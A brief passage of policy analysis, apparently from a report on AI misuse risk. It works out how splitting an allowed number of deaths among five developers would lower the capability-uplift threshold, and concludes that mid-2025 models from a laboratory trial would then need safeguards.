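The result would still depend on who shares the allowance. If five developers with separate groups of attackers had to split the allowed 20 deaths equally, each could add only 4, and the capability threshold would fall from 2.5 to about 1.3 times the baseline. The mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial would then need safeguards even at the central estimate of 1.42 times the baseline.
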